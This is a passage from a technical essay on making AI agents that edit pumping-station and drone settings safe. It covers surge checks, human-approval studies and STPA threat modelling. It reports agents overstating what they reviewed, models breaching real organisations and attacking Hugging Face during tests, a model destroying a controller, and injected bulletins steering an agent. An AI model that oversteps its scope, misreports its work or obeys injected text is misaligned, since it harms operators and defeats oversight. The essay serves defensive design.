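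The pipe already holds 6 bar, so the pressure peaks at about 24 bar, and the pipe is rated for 16. It might survive, because manufacturers leave a margin above the rating, but routine valve closures should not use up that margin.

The full surge develops only if the valve shuts before the wave has gone to the far end of the pipe and back. With *L* for the pipe's length and *a* for the wave speed, the round trip takes 2*L*/*a*, which is 2 seconds here. If the far end opens into a tank, the wave comes back as a drop in pressure that relieves the valve. A closure of 1.5 seconds is over before that relief arrives. In a slower closure, the returning waves cancel part of the rise. If the flow falls at a steady rate, a common approximation is:

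```
surge = full surge x (2L / a) / closing time
      = 18 bar x 2 s / 20 s
      = 1.8 bar
```

The peak is then 7.8 bar, which doesn't set off the alarm. The real peak could be higher, since many valves cut off most of the flow in the last part of their travel.

| Closing time | Device's range check | Peak pressure | Check against the pipe's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | Accept | 7.8 bar | Accept |
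| 5 s | Accept | 13.2 bar | Accept |
| 3 s | Accept | 18 bar | Refuse |
| 1.5 s | Accept | 24 bar | Refuse |

The better check takes a few lines of code. It needs the pipe's length, rating and wave speed, along with the pressure and flow. The valve's manufacturer could not have known any of these values when setting the accepted range.

### Other harmful values that pass a range check

Two settings can each be safe alone but unsafe together. At this flow, shortening the closing time from 20 seconds to 4 gives a peak pressure of 15 bar, and raising the pressure setpoint to 8 bar while keeping the 20-second closure gives 9.8 bar. Making both changes gives 17 bar. A program that checks only the changed line would accept both changes, one after the other, so the check has to cover the whole file each time.

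Similarly, a limit on step size treats every one-second cut in closing time as equal, although the effect depends on the starting value. Cutting the time from 20 seconds to 19 adds less than 0.1 bar to the surge, while cutting it from 4 seconds to 3 adds 3 bar.

A setting may also be safe in only one operating state. Closing the valve in 5 seconds is acceptable when the water flows at 1.5 metres per second, but if demand raises the flow to 2.5 metres per second, the pressure peaks at 18 bar. A check that uses the flow at the time of approval could therefore accept a setting that later damages the pipe. The check should use the highest flow at which the valve might close.

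Changes to alarms are the hardest to check. If the agent raises the alarm threshold from 9 bar to 15, the surge calculation gives the same result, because the pressure hasn't changed. The harm comes later, when a faulty sensor makes the pumps hold 12 bar and no alarm sounds. To catch this, an engineer has to list the faults the alarm is meant to reveal, and the program has to test the new threshold against each one.

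### Drone settings that are in range and unstable

The problem also arises in flight control. In *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) looked for harmful combinations among 20 ArduPilot parameters while keeping every value in its published range. Their program, LGDFuzzer, is one of the pre-flight checkers that Han and colleagues designed RisConFix to supplement.

LGDFuzzer first trains a neural network on logs of stable flights to predict how the drone will move next. A genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines an initial set of 1,000 configurations, keeping those with the largest predicted deviation. Finally, the worst candidates are flown on a standard mission in a simulator.

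The program flagged 2,319 configurations, and 2,036 of them (88%) misbehaved in the simulator. The researchers also verified 106 bad configurations on real drones. In one real flight, a drone left its route and kept drifting after the researchers manually switched it to landing mode. These counts show that many in-range combinations are harmful, but not how common they are among ordinary settings, because the search favours configurations that are likely to misbehave.

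Narrowing the allowed range of each parameter is a poor remedy. Han, Ma and their co-authors calculated alternative ranges that trade safety against flexibility. The strictest example they print excludes all but one of the 2,036 bad configurations, but also excludes 256 of the 283 that had flown acceptably. A looser example keeps 103 of the good configurations but also allows 133 bad ones. Separate limits on each parameter can't match a safe region whose boundaries depend on several parameters at once.

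Automated checkers also miss harmful settings. RVFuzzer, an older program, narrows each range by testing the midpoint and moving on if the drone flies well there, so it can miss bad values between two good ones. LGDFuzzer searched six parameters inside the ranges that RVFuzzer's more thorough method had approved. It flagged 727 configurations, of which 185 failed in simulation, so about three-quarters of its warnings there were false.

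The researchers tested the neural network itself on 1,500 configurations that they had labelled by simulation. The version they chose had an accuracy of 86.9%, a precision of 87.8% (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and a recall of 98.8% (the share of true positives that it found). These figures imply that about 88% of the configurations belonged to one class, so a program that always chose that class would have been slightly more accurate. Most of the system's ability to tell good configurations from bad probably came from the simulator.

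A check can also apply at the wrong moment. ArduPilot rejects 564 of the 2,036 bad configurations before take-off but accepts them once the drone is in the air. RisConFix uploads its repairs in flight, so unless later versions of ArduPilot have fixed this, the model's values bypass a check that already exists. The pumping station would have the same weakness if the loader validated the file only at start-up.

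### What a simulation can and cannot catch

Searching for every bad combination of settings is much harder than judging one proposal. A simulated drone mission usually took between 20 and 120 seconds, which is too slow for a drone in trouble but fast enough for a pumping station that changes a few settings a day. The water company could test each proposed file on a model of the pipe by simulating the valve closing at several flows.

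The more dangerous error is for a simulation to pass a harmful setting. The drone study doesn't estimate how often this happens, because all 106 configurations in its real-world checks had already been identified as bad. To find out, a company would also need to test a sample of settings that passed, starting at low flow.

Both a simulation and a formula need accurate data about the plant. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) reports that the documentation of such systems is often fragmented, outdated or missing, because the equipment stays in service for a long time and comes from several suppliers. The paper covers network and system diagrams, but a record of pipework can go out of date in the same way. If someone has extended a pipe from 600 to 1,200 metres and the water company's drawing still shows the old length, the check will accept a 3-second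 closure because it calculates a peak of 12 bar, when the true peak is 18 bar.

The agent shouldn't supply the missing numbers either. If it can take the pipe's length from a document, an attacker may be able to change the length as well as the closing time.

### How often people approve harmful requests

An engineer may remember that somebody extended a pipe after the plant drawing was made, which no program can work out from the drawing. That is a good reason to keep people in the process, but the evidence on how well they catch planted errors is discouraging.

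The largest test comes from programming. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

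Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. An engineer responsible for a water main would probably check more carefully. But the testers only had to read the command to see the danger, whereas a closing time of 1.5 seconds looks dangerous only to someone who knows the pipe or does the calculation.

The reason for a request also affects how people judge it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on each action individually approved 40% of these overreaching actions. They approved 88% of calls to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% of public posts announcing that the user was travelling. A request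 to shorten a closing time "to reduce seal wear" resembles the airport call because it sounds like part of the job.

Yan also tested automatic screening, in which a model handled some actions itself and referred the rest to a person. The model referred all seven excessive actions, but people still approved 46% of them. Participants who wrote standing rules did worse, mostly because they chose "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, so a company can't judge its approval process by asking engineers whether they feel in control.

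Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, though less than one might hope. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

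| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Real products should be wrong less often, but this may not make review safer. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites research in which more accurate automation made people more prone to the bias and less able to notice the rare failure. People sometimes look at contrary evidence and still don't take it in. An agent that proposes 200 sensible settings in a row builds the reviewer's trust, as the first ten mammograms did in the experiment, and an attacker can exploit that trust to get a harmful setting approved.

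Evidence from control rooms is more limited. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) found that a decision-support system improved operators' performance in a simulated plant and reduced their mental workload. It also warns that operators may lose awareness of the plant's condition as they come to depend on the system's guidance. These findings do not show how often operators would accept a harmful setpoint.

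### Showing the effect instead of the number

Supporters of human approval can fairly reply that these reviewers saw the wrong information. An engineer would struggle to see the problem in "Closing time: 20 → 1.5" but would easily see it in "peak pressure: 24 bar, pipe rated for 16".

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on office tasks. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Some unsafe requests looked harmless alone and broke the user's instructions only when combined with earlier steps. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file that it had built from forbidden data. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

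| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Reviewers clearly made fewer mistakes when they had more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect, compared with showing the full log, is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the plausible difference ranges from 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. With either display, reviewers approved 7 of the 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps.

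Even with the best display, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also saw correct statements of the effect, which a working system would have to produce itself. In a separate test, the program that tracks these effects detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no useful warning about the rest.

At the pumping station, a program that can calculate a peak pressure of 24 bar and compare it with the 16 bar limit can also reject the change, so there is little point in asking a tired engineer to do it. The display is more useful when there is no firm limit, as with a new alarm threshold, or when the engineer knows something the program doesn't, such as that a pipe with a peak of 15 bar is corroded.

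### A second reviewer

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of harmful settings would both miss only 16% if their errors were independent, but the errors of two engineers who read the same persuasive bulletin are not. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in recruitment, cites a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. In that study, people who had learned about the bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than those who hadn't. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success from training and reminders in general, so a company shouldn't count on them.

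Adding a human reviewer to an automated check doesn't always help much. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The hired testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. A reviewer adds most when they know something the program doesn't, and the hired testers had no such knowledge.

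A second language model is inexpensive and doesn't get tired, but it may be worst at detecting harmful values, the errors the station most needs it to catch. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into correct runs of a medical agent and had six models judge the 416 faulty versions. Incorrectly reported clinical values were the hardest errors to detect. Showing the models the agent's reasoning made them worse at detecting these errors, while showing them the actual responses from the medical records system made them much better at telling unsafe actions from correct ones. A reviewing model at the station should therefore receive the proposed value and the pipe's data, but not the agent's explanation. It also shouldn't read the bulletin, which could contain an injection aimed at the reviewer.

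The agent's word that it has checked the drawings isn't reliable, and the runner's log of opened files is better evidence. In the tests for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs, and most of the reports on those runs either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

### Protection that does not depend on recognising the value

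The company can also fit the valve's actuator with a mechanical damper that prevents the valve from closing in less than 4 seconds. At the present flow, this would keep the peak pressure at about 15 bar whatever number the file contains, so nobody would have to notice that 1.5 is a bad value.

A relief valve can also work, but only if it opens quickly enough. The pressure in this example peaks within 1.5 seconds, so a valve chosen for slow overpressure may open too late. An engineer has to size the protection for the surge.

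The damper also prevents a faster closure in an emergency, and a 4-second closure would be too fast if the flow rose to 2.5 metres per second. No device on the pipe can correct an alarm threshold that is too high, though a separate pressure switch with its own fixed limit could sound an alarm regardless of the threshold in the file.

### An experiment with planted settings

Most of the human evidence comes from coding, office work and medicine, so the useful next step is to study water-company engineers in a simulated control room. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) is a suitable model. It compared operators with and without AI suggestions in a simulated formaldehyde plant, which had alarms, procedures and a panel for the suggestions.

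In the new experiment, an agent would propose changes during a normal shift. Most would be sound, but a few would be harmful in one of the ways described above: too fast for the pipe, unsafe in combination, the last of many small steps, safe only at low flow, or damaging to an alarm. The engineers would see either the changed number alone or the number with its predicted effect. The same proposals would also go through a range check and a pipe calculation, once with correct drawings and once with outdated ones. The main results would be the share of harmful settings each method stopped and the share of good ones it refused.

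Tests should also vary the agent's general reliability. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes researchers who argue for testing people and AI together when the AI performs well, moderately and poorly. An engineer who catches an unreliable agent's errors may stop checking for them when the agent is usually right.

Harmful proposals have to be rare, so the experiment needs many engineers. Distinguishing a miss rate of 30% from one of 20% takes roughly 290 harmful proposals per display, even if every decision is independent. With one planted error per engineer, as in Anthropic's study, comparing two displays would require nearly 600 engineers. Planting several errors per shift would reduce that number but would also make the engineers more alert. A practical compromise is for several water companies to plant an occasional harmful proposal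 in their real approval queues, with a separate block to keep it from reaching the plant, and to pool the results over a year.

If engineers who saw the predicted effect stopped nearly all the harmful settings, including those the calculation missed because of an old drawing, the company would have good reason to rely heavily on human approval. If they mostly stopped settings the calculation had already rejected, the engineers' time would be better spent correcting the drawings and choosing the limits.

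## Whether the agent's own errors belong in the threat model

An altered bulletin is only one way the pumping station could end up with a closing time of 1.5 seconds. The model might invent the figure. It might misread a request to cut the closing time by 1.5 seconds as a request to cut it to 1.5 seconds. Or an engineer might ask only for a report on seal wear, and the agent might also shorten the closing time. The danger to the pipe is the same in each case, but only the altered bulletin involves an attacker.

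Security analysts traditionally start from an adversary and work out what that adversary could do, while safety analysts start from a hazard, such as too much pressure in a pipe, and work out what could lead to it. Many companies give the two jobs to different people, and a company that uses an agent has to decide whether that division still makes sense.

### The case for separate analyses

An attacker would choose the most harmful value, whereas an error produces a harmful one only by chance. The surge calculation for this pipe shows that any closing time under 3.6 seconds takes the pressure above the 16 bar rating. The valve's controller accepts 1 to 60 seconds, so if the model invented values evenly across that range, about 4% of them would be harmful.

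Errors and attacks also require different evidence. Clean trials on ordinary bulletins are useful evidence about the agent's own errors, but not about attacks. Two independent checks that each miss one error in 100 together miss about one in 10,000, but this calculation doesn't hold for an attacker who knows both checks and will look for a value that passes both.

Different people also have to act on findings about attacks than on findings about the agent's own errors. A list of working attacks should stay confidential until somebody fixes the flaws, whereas every operator should hear about a near miss. The definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 also distinguishes attacks from the agent's errors after an incident has happened.

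### The case for a joint analysis

A number the model invents goes through the same runner, loader and PLC as one an attacker injects. A program that calculates the peak pressure rejects both, regardless of their source. A team that treats the model as compromised has therefore already dealt with many of the wrong values the model could produce by mistake.

Errors and attacks can also look the same in the bulletin itself. Suppose a clerk at the supplier types 1.5 where the engineer wrote 15. An attacker might have produced an identical page, with the same consequences. A security team that excluded errors would have to ignore the page if the clerk had mistyped it but analyse it if an outsider had edited it.

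Even when nobody is attacking them, agents attempt actions that a control has to refuse, as they did at Joo and Kim's plant and at Microsoft. The injection studies, by contrast, document no confirmed case of physical damage outside a test. The agent's own errors are probably more common than attacks, which is a reason to include them in the threat model.

Some analysts already combine attacks with the model's own errors. A test case from SERC (2025), a US research centre for systems engineering, lists both malicious users who obtain harmful content and unacceptable output in response to an innocent prompt.

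### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The best-developed method for a joint analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from safety engineering. It assumes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*). One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its leg sensors gave a false signal of touchdown when the legs unfolded. Engineers could expect this signal, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

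STPA has four steps. In the first, the team lists losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the station, the list could begin like this:

```
L-1  People suffer injury
L-2  Pipes or equipment suffer damage
L-3  Customers lose their water supply

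H-1  Pressure in the pipe exceeds 16 bar         [L-1, L-2, L-3]
H-2  Water keeps flowing into a burst section    [L-1, L-2, L-3]
```

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, which here is that the pressure must not exceed 16 bar. The team can add a second constraint in case the first is violated, for example that something must relieve the pressure before the pipe breaks.

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives.

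```
CONTROL (down)                                   FEEDBACK (up)

                        engineer
task, approval           |    ^        reports, proposals
                         v    |
                        agent  <------ supplier bulletins
new closing time         |    ^        sensor logs
                         v    |
                     loader and PLC
open, close              |    ^        pressure, flow, position
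                         v    |
                     valve and pipe
```

This drawing contains much the same boxes as a data flow diagram of the station, but it makes the team ask how each controller would learn that its last action had gone wrong. If the sensor log stores one pressure reading a minute, it may miss a surge that lasts a few seconds. The agent could then set a bad closing time, see normal readings after the next closure and conclude that the change had worked.

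### The command to change the valve's closing time

In the third step, the analyst checks each command in the drawing for unsafe control actions, meaning circumstances in which the command or its absence would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways, and Leveson and Thomas maintain that there are no others.

| How the command is unsafe | Example at the station | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The closing time is 4 seconds, demand raises the flow to 2.5 metres per second, and the agent leaves the setting alone | H-1 |
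| Given when it causes harm | The agent sets 1.5 seconds while water may flow at 1.5 metres per second | H-1 |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The agent raises the pressure setpoint from 6 bar to 8 before lengthening the closing time from 4 seconds to 20 | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply to a single write | None |

The wrong-order error in the example is easy to miss because the old and new configurations are both safe. The pressure exceeds the pipe's rating only if the valve closes between the two changes.

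The last row applies only to commands that continue over time, such as holding a brake. Suppose the agent shortens the closing time to 5 seconds for an emergency at low flow and never changes it back. The analyst records this under one of the other headings, because the command to restore the old value is missing or late. A closing time of 60 seconds can also be harmful, because water would pour into a burst section for up to a minute, which is H-2.

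In the fourth step, the team works backwards from each unsafe control action to the scenarios that could cause it. The controller may have failed, its decision procedure may be flawed, its model of the process may be wrong, or another controller may have given it a bad command. A correct command may go wrong on its way to the equipment. To cover security, the team also asks whether an adversary could introduce the flaw.

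The table below lists scenarios for a valve that closes too fast.

| Scenario | Would a team using only STRIDE's six threat types find it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker alters the supplier's bulletin | Yes, as tampering |
| The supplier makes a typing error in the bulletin | No, though the team would probably consider the same text from an attacker |
| The model invents a closing time | No |
| The agent misreads "by 1.5 seconds" as "to 1.5 seconds" | No |
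| The agent has to report on seal wear and changes the setting as well | Perhaps, as elevation of privilege |
| The agent relies on an hour-old reading that shows low flow | Only if the team imagines someone delaying or altering the reading |
| The agent correctly writes 20, but a new PLC counts in tenths of a second, so the valve closes in 2 seconds | No |

A STRIDE team that assumes the worst of the model's output would still have the loader limit the closing time, which would stop most of these values whatever their cause. The limit would not stop the error in the last row if the loader checks the number before sending it, because 20 is a valid closing time. The team would also have no reason to consider a command that never came. STRIDE is less likely to miss wrong values here than omissions, old readings, changes made in the wrong order and mistakes made after the agent has finished.

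STPA, in turn, can miss security threats. A team that applied it only to this command would not find that the agent could leak the station's settings, because none of the three losses involves confidential information. The team can add that loss, but only if it thinks of it. The team also still needs the catalogues of known attacks, because the added question about an adversary does not describe what attackers can do.

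*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) shows that a single STPA analysis can produce both kinds of finding. It applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The findings included an unlogged call to the model, a report e-mailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steered the tool's analysis. STRIDE would classify the missing log as repudiation and the altered description as tampering, but the premature report fits none of its six types well.

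Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older hazard analysis methods found and many more, at lower cost. However, they teach STPA, and the comparisons they name were with other safety methods, not with STRIDE.

### The Software Engineering Institute's analyses

The Software Engineering Institute (2026), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, teaches STPA for examining the safety and security of systems that include AI. Its researchers had already applied the method to language models in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024), which analysed a system for answering questions about military planning orders that can run to more than 100 pages.

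Schulker listed 17 unsafe control actions. Most are ordinary faults, such as a search that returns irrelevant records, an answer that is false or late, or a person who does not oversee the output. Two are clearly about security: the model reveals information it should withhold, and the system lets in unauthorised people. He matched the list against published measures of language-model performance and found that the literature did not help to measure the security risks. Both kinds of problem fitted into one list, but the team could not have tested for both with the same measurements, as people who favour separate analyses would expect. The literature has grown a great deal since 2024, and the system could only answer questions, so the analysis is of little use for understanding agents that write settings.

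*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a later exercise that came closer to physical equipment, a wargame about a drone swarm guarding a base. An agent directs the drones, and one person supervises them. The defending team used a security version of STPA to predict attacks and choose defences. The attacking team knew only part of the design and used a modified version to plan its attacks.

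| Result | Attacks, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Relevant to the system | 20 |
| Anticipated by the defenders | 10 |
| Fully successful | 3 |
| Partly successful | 7 |

The drones left their route to investigate anything ambiguous, and one successful attack exploited this. The attackers could create a distraction in one place and approach from another, and the defenders had no countermeasure. A stray animal might draw a drone away just as well. This fits Walsh and colleagues' argument that accidents and attacks should be analysed together because they arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent.

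Other attacks in the exercise have no natural counterpart. People are unlikely to accidentally wear a pattern designed to hide them from image-recognition software. The defenders also failed to anticipate 11 of the 21 attacks, so hazard analysis alone was not enough, and somebody had to play the attacker. No team used STRIDE for comparison. The exercise also seems to have been largely on paper, since Walsh and colleagues concluded that the pattern attack needed a practical test.

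### A ruined controller and agents outside their scope

In September 2026, the security company Forescout reported an experiment in which an AI model, with a lot of help from a researcher, adapted attack code for one industrial controller to work on a similar one. The experiment used a real controller, which the model left permanently unusable while trying to extend the code. Nobody had attacked the model, which in Forescout's words "did what we asked it to do", but the researchers had not wanted that outcome.

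Forescout concludes that the more immediate risk is an authorised agent taking the wrong action, rather than an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller. One ruined device is not enough to estimate how often this would happen. Adapting attack code is also far riskier than changing a setpoint, and the pumping station's agent has no tool for it. But the result exposes a weakness in rollback, which works only if the controller still accepts the old configuration. The water company should therefore keep a spare PLC and a copy of its program as well as the last good file.

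Agents have also gone beyond the systems their developers meant them to touch. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that same month.

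Both disclosures involved security tests, so they are poor evidence of how often a maintenance agent would exceed its task. They do give a much stronger reason not to assume that an agent will stay within its assigned scope, since two leading developers could not rely on this with their own models. The station's threat model should therefore cover every setting, file and network address the agent can reach, including those it has no reason to use.

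*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the wider risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. It identifies eight hazards and inverts them into constraints. The same step at the station would produce the rule that the agent can change only the settings on a fixed list, a rule already in the guarded write path.

### Controls for attacks, for errors and for both

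| Control | Helps against an attacker? | Helps against the agent's own errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Peak-pressure check on the whole configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Damper or other independent protection | Yes | Yes |
| Short list of settings the agent can change | Yes | Yes |
| Staged change with rollback | Less, because an attacker can choose a setting that does harm later | Yes, if the harm develops slowly |
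| Rule against values that outside text has influenced | Yes | Only if the error comes from outside text |
| Supplier's signature on bulletins | Yes, if the alteration came after signing | No |
| Authentication of the loader | Yes | No |
| Repeating a request back to the engineer before acting | Little | Yes, for misread requests |
| Age limit on sensor readings | Little | Yes |

The provenance rule covers less than it appears to. If the model invents a closing time in a session that contains only sensor logs, the monitor lets it through because no outside text has influenced the value. The company could instead accept a closing time only if it appears in a table that an engineer has approved for the current flow. That would stop an invented number as well as an attacker's, but it would also take away most of the agent's freedom over the setting.

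Omissions need a different sort of rule. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that manages a calendar. In its example, which involves no attacker, the agent moves a meeting that clashes with a user's medical appointment and reveals the reason for the appointment in an e-mail to colleagues. Doshi and colleagues derive requirements from such losses and turn them into four kinds of rule, which a program outside the agent would enforce. The rules block an action, require it, allow it without confirmation or make the agent ask the user first.

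Rules that require an action are the most useful addition to the monitors described earlier, which can refuse a bad write but do nothing when the agent omits a necessary one. In the calendar example, the agent has to notify every attendee after it changes an event. At the station, a rule could require a new surge calculation whenever the flow exceeds what the last calculation allowed for, and alert an engineer if the closing time is too short. This would help whether the model overlooked the change in flow or an attacker's text persuaded it to do nothing.

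Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a requirement. Alloy quickly found violations when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. The researchers leave for later work the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent, so the result shows that the rules are consistent with the requirements, but not that they would be effective in practice.

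The pressure check, the damper and the short list of settings help against both errors and attacks, so the water company can buy them without first settling which is more common. The proportion of errors to attacks matters when it decides how to spend the rest of its budget.

### Incident data for dividing the effort

To divide the rest sensibly, water companies would need records of harmful proposals, including those that a control stopped. Burst pipes alone would be too rare to count. Each record should contain:

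- the task that the engineer gave the agent
- everything the agent read before it made the proposal
- the proposed value and the peak pressure it would have caused
- the control that stopped it, if any did

The companies would also have to count all the proposals their agents made, because ten harmful proposals out of 500 is a much higher rate than ten out of 50,000.

Investigators could then sort the cases by cause. Because the model's output varies, they would rerun the job 50 times with the bulletin and 50 times without it, on a test copy that cannot reach the plant. If the harmful value appeared only with the bulletin, the bulletin probably caused it, and investigators could compare it with the supplier's own copy to see whether somebody had altered it. If the value appeared about equally often in both sets, the model was probably making its own mistake.

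For each cause, the expected damage per year is the number of harmful proposals per year, multiplied by the share that would get past the controls and by the average damage when one does. This estimate works reasonably well for errors but badly for attacks, because a record with no attacks is weak evidence that none will come. If 20 stations ran for three years without an attack, the same reasoning as for clean trials would put the upper limit at 3 attacks per 60 station-years. That is one attack per station every 20 years, or one a year across the 20 stations. This limit also assumes that attacks on different stations are independent, but one altered bulletin could, on the same day, reach every station that uses the same valve.

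The company should therefore not divide its budget simply in proportion to the number of cases. If nearly all the harmful proposals came from misread requests and old readings, it should spend most of the remainder on clearer request forms, fresher data and better tests, and keep the basic protections against altered bulletins. If investigators traced even two or three cases to deliberate alteration, signatures and provenance rules should come first, because an attacker whose bulletin has failed can send a better one, whereas a units error in the loader should stay fixed once an engineer corrects it.
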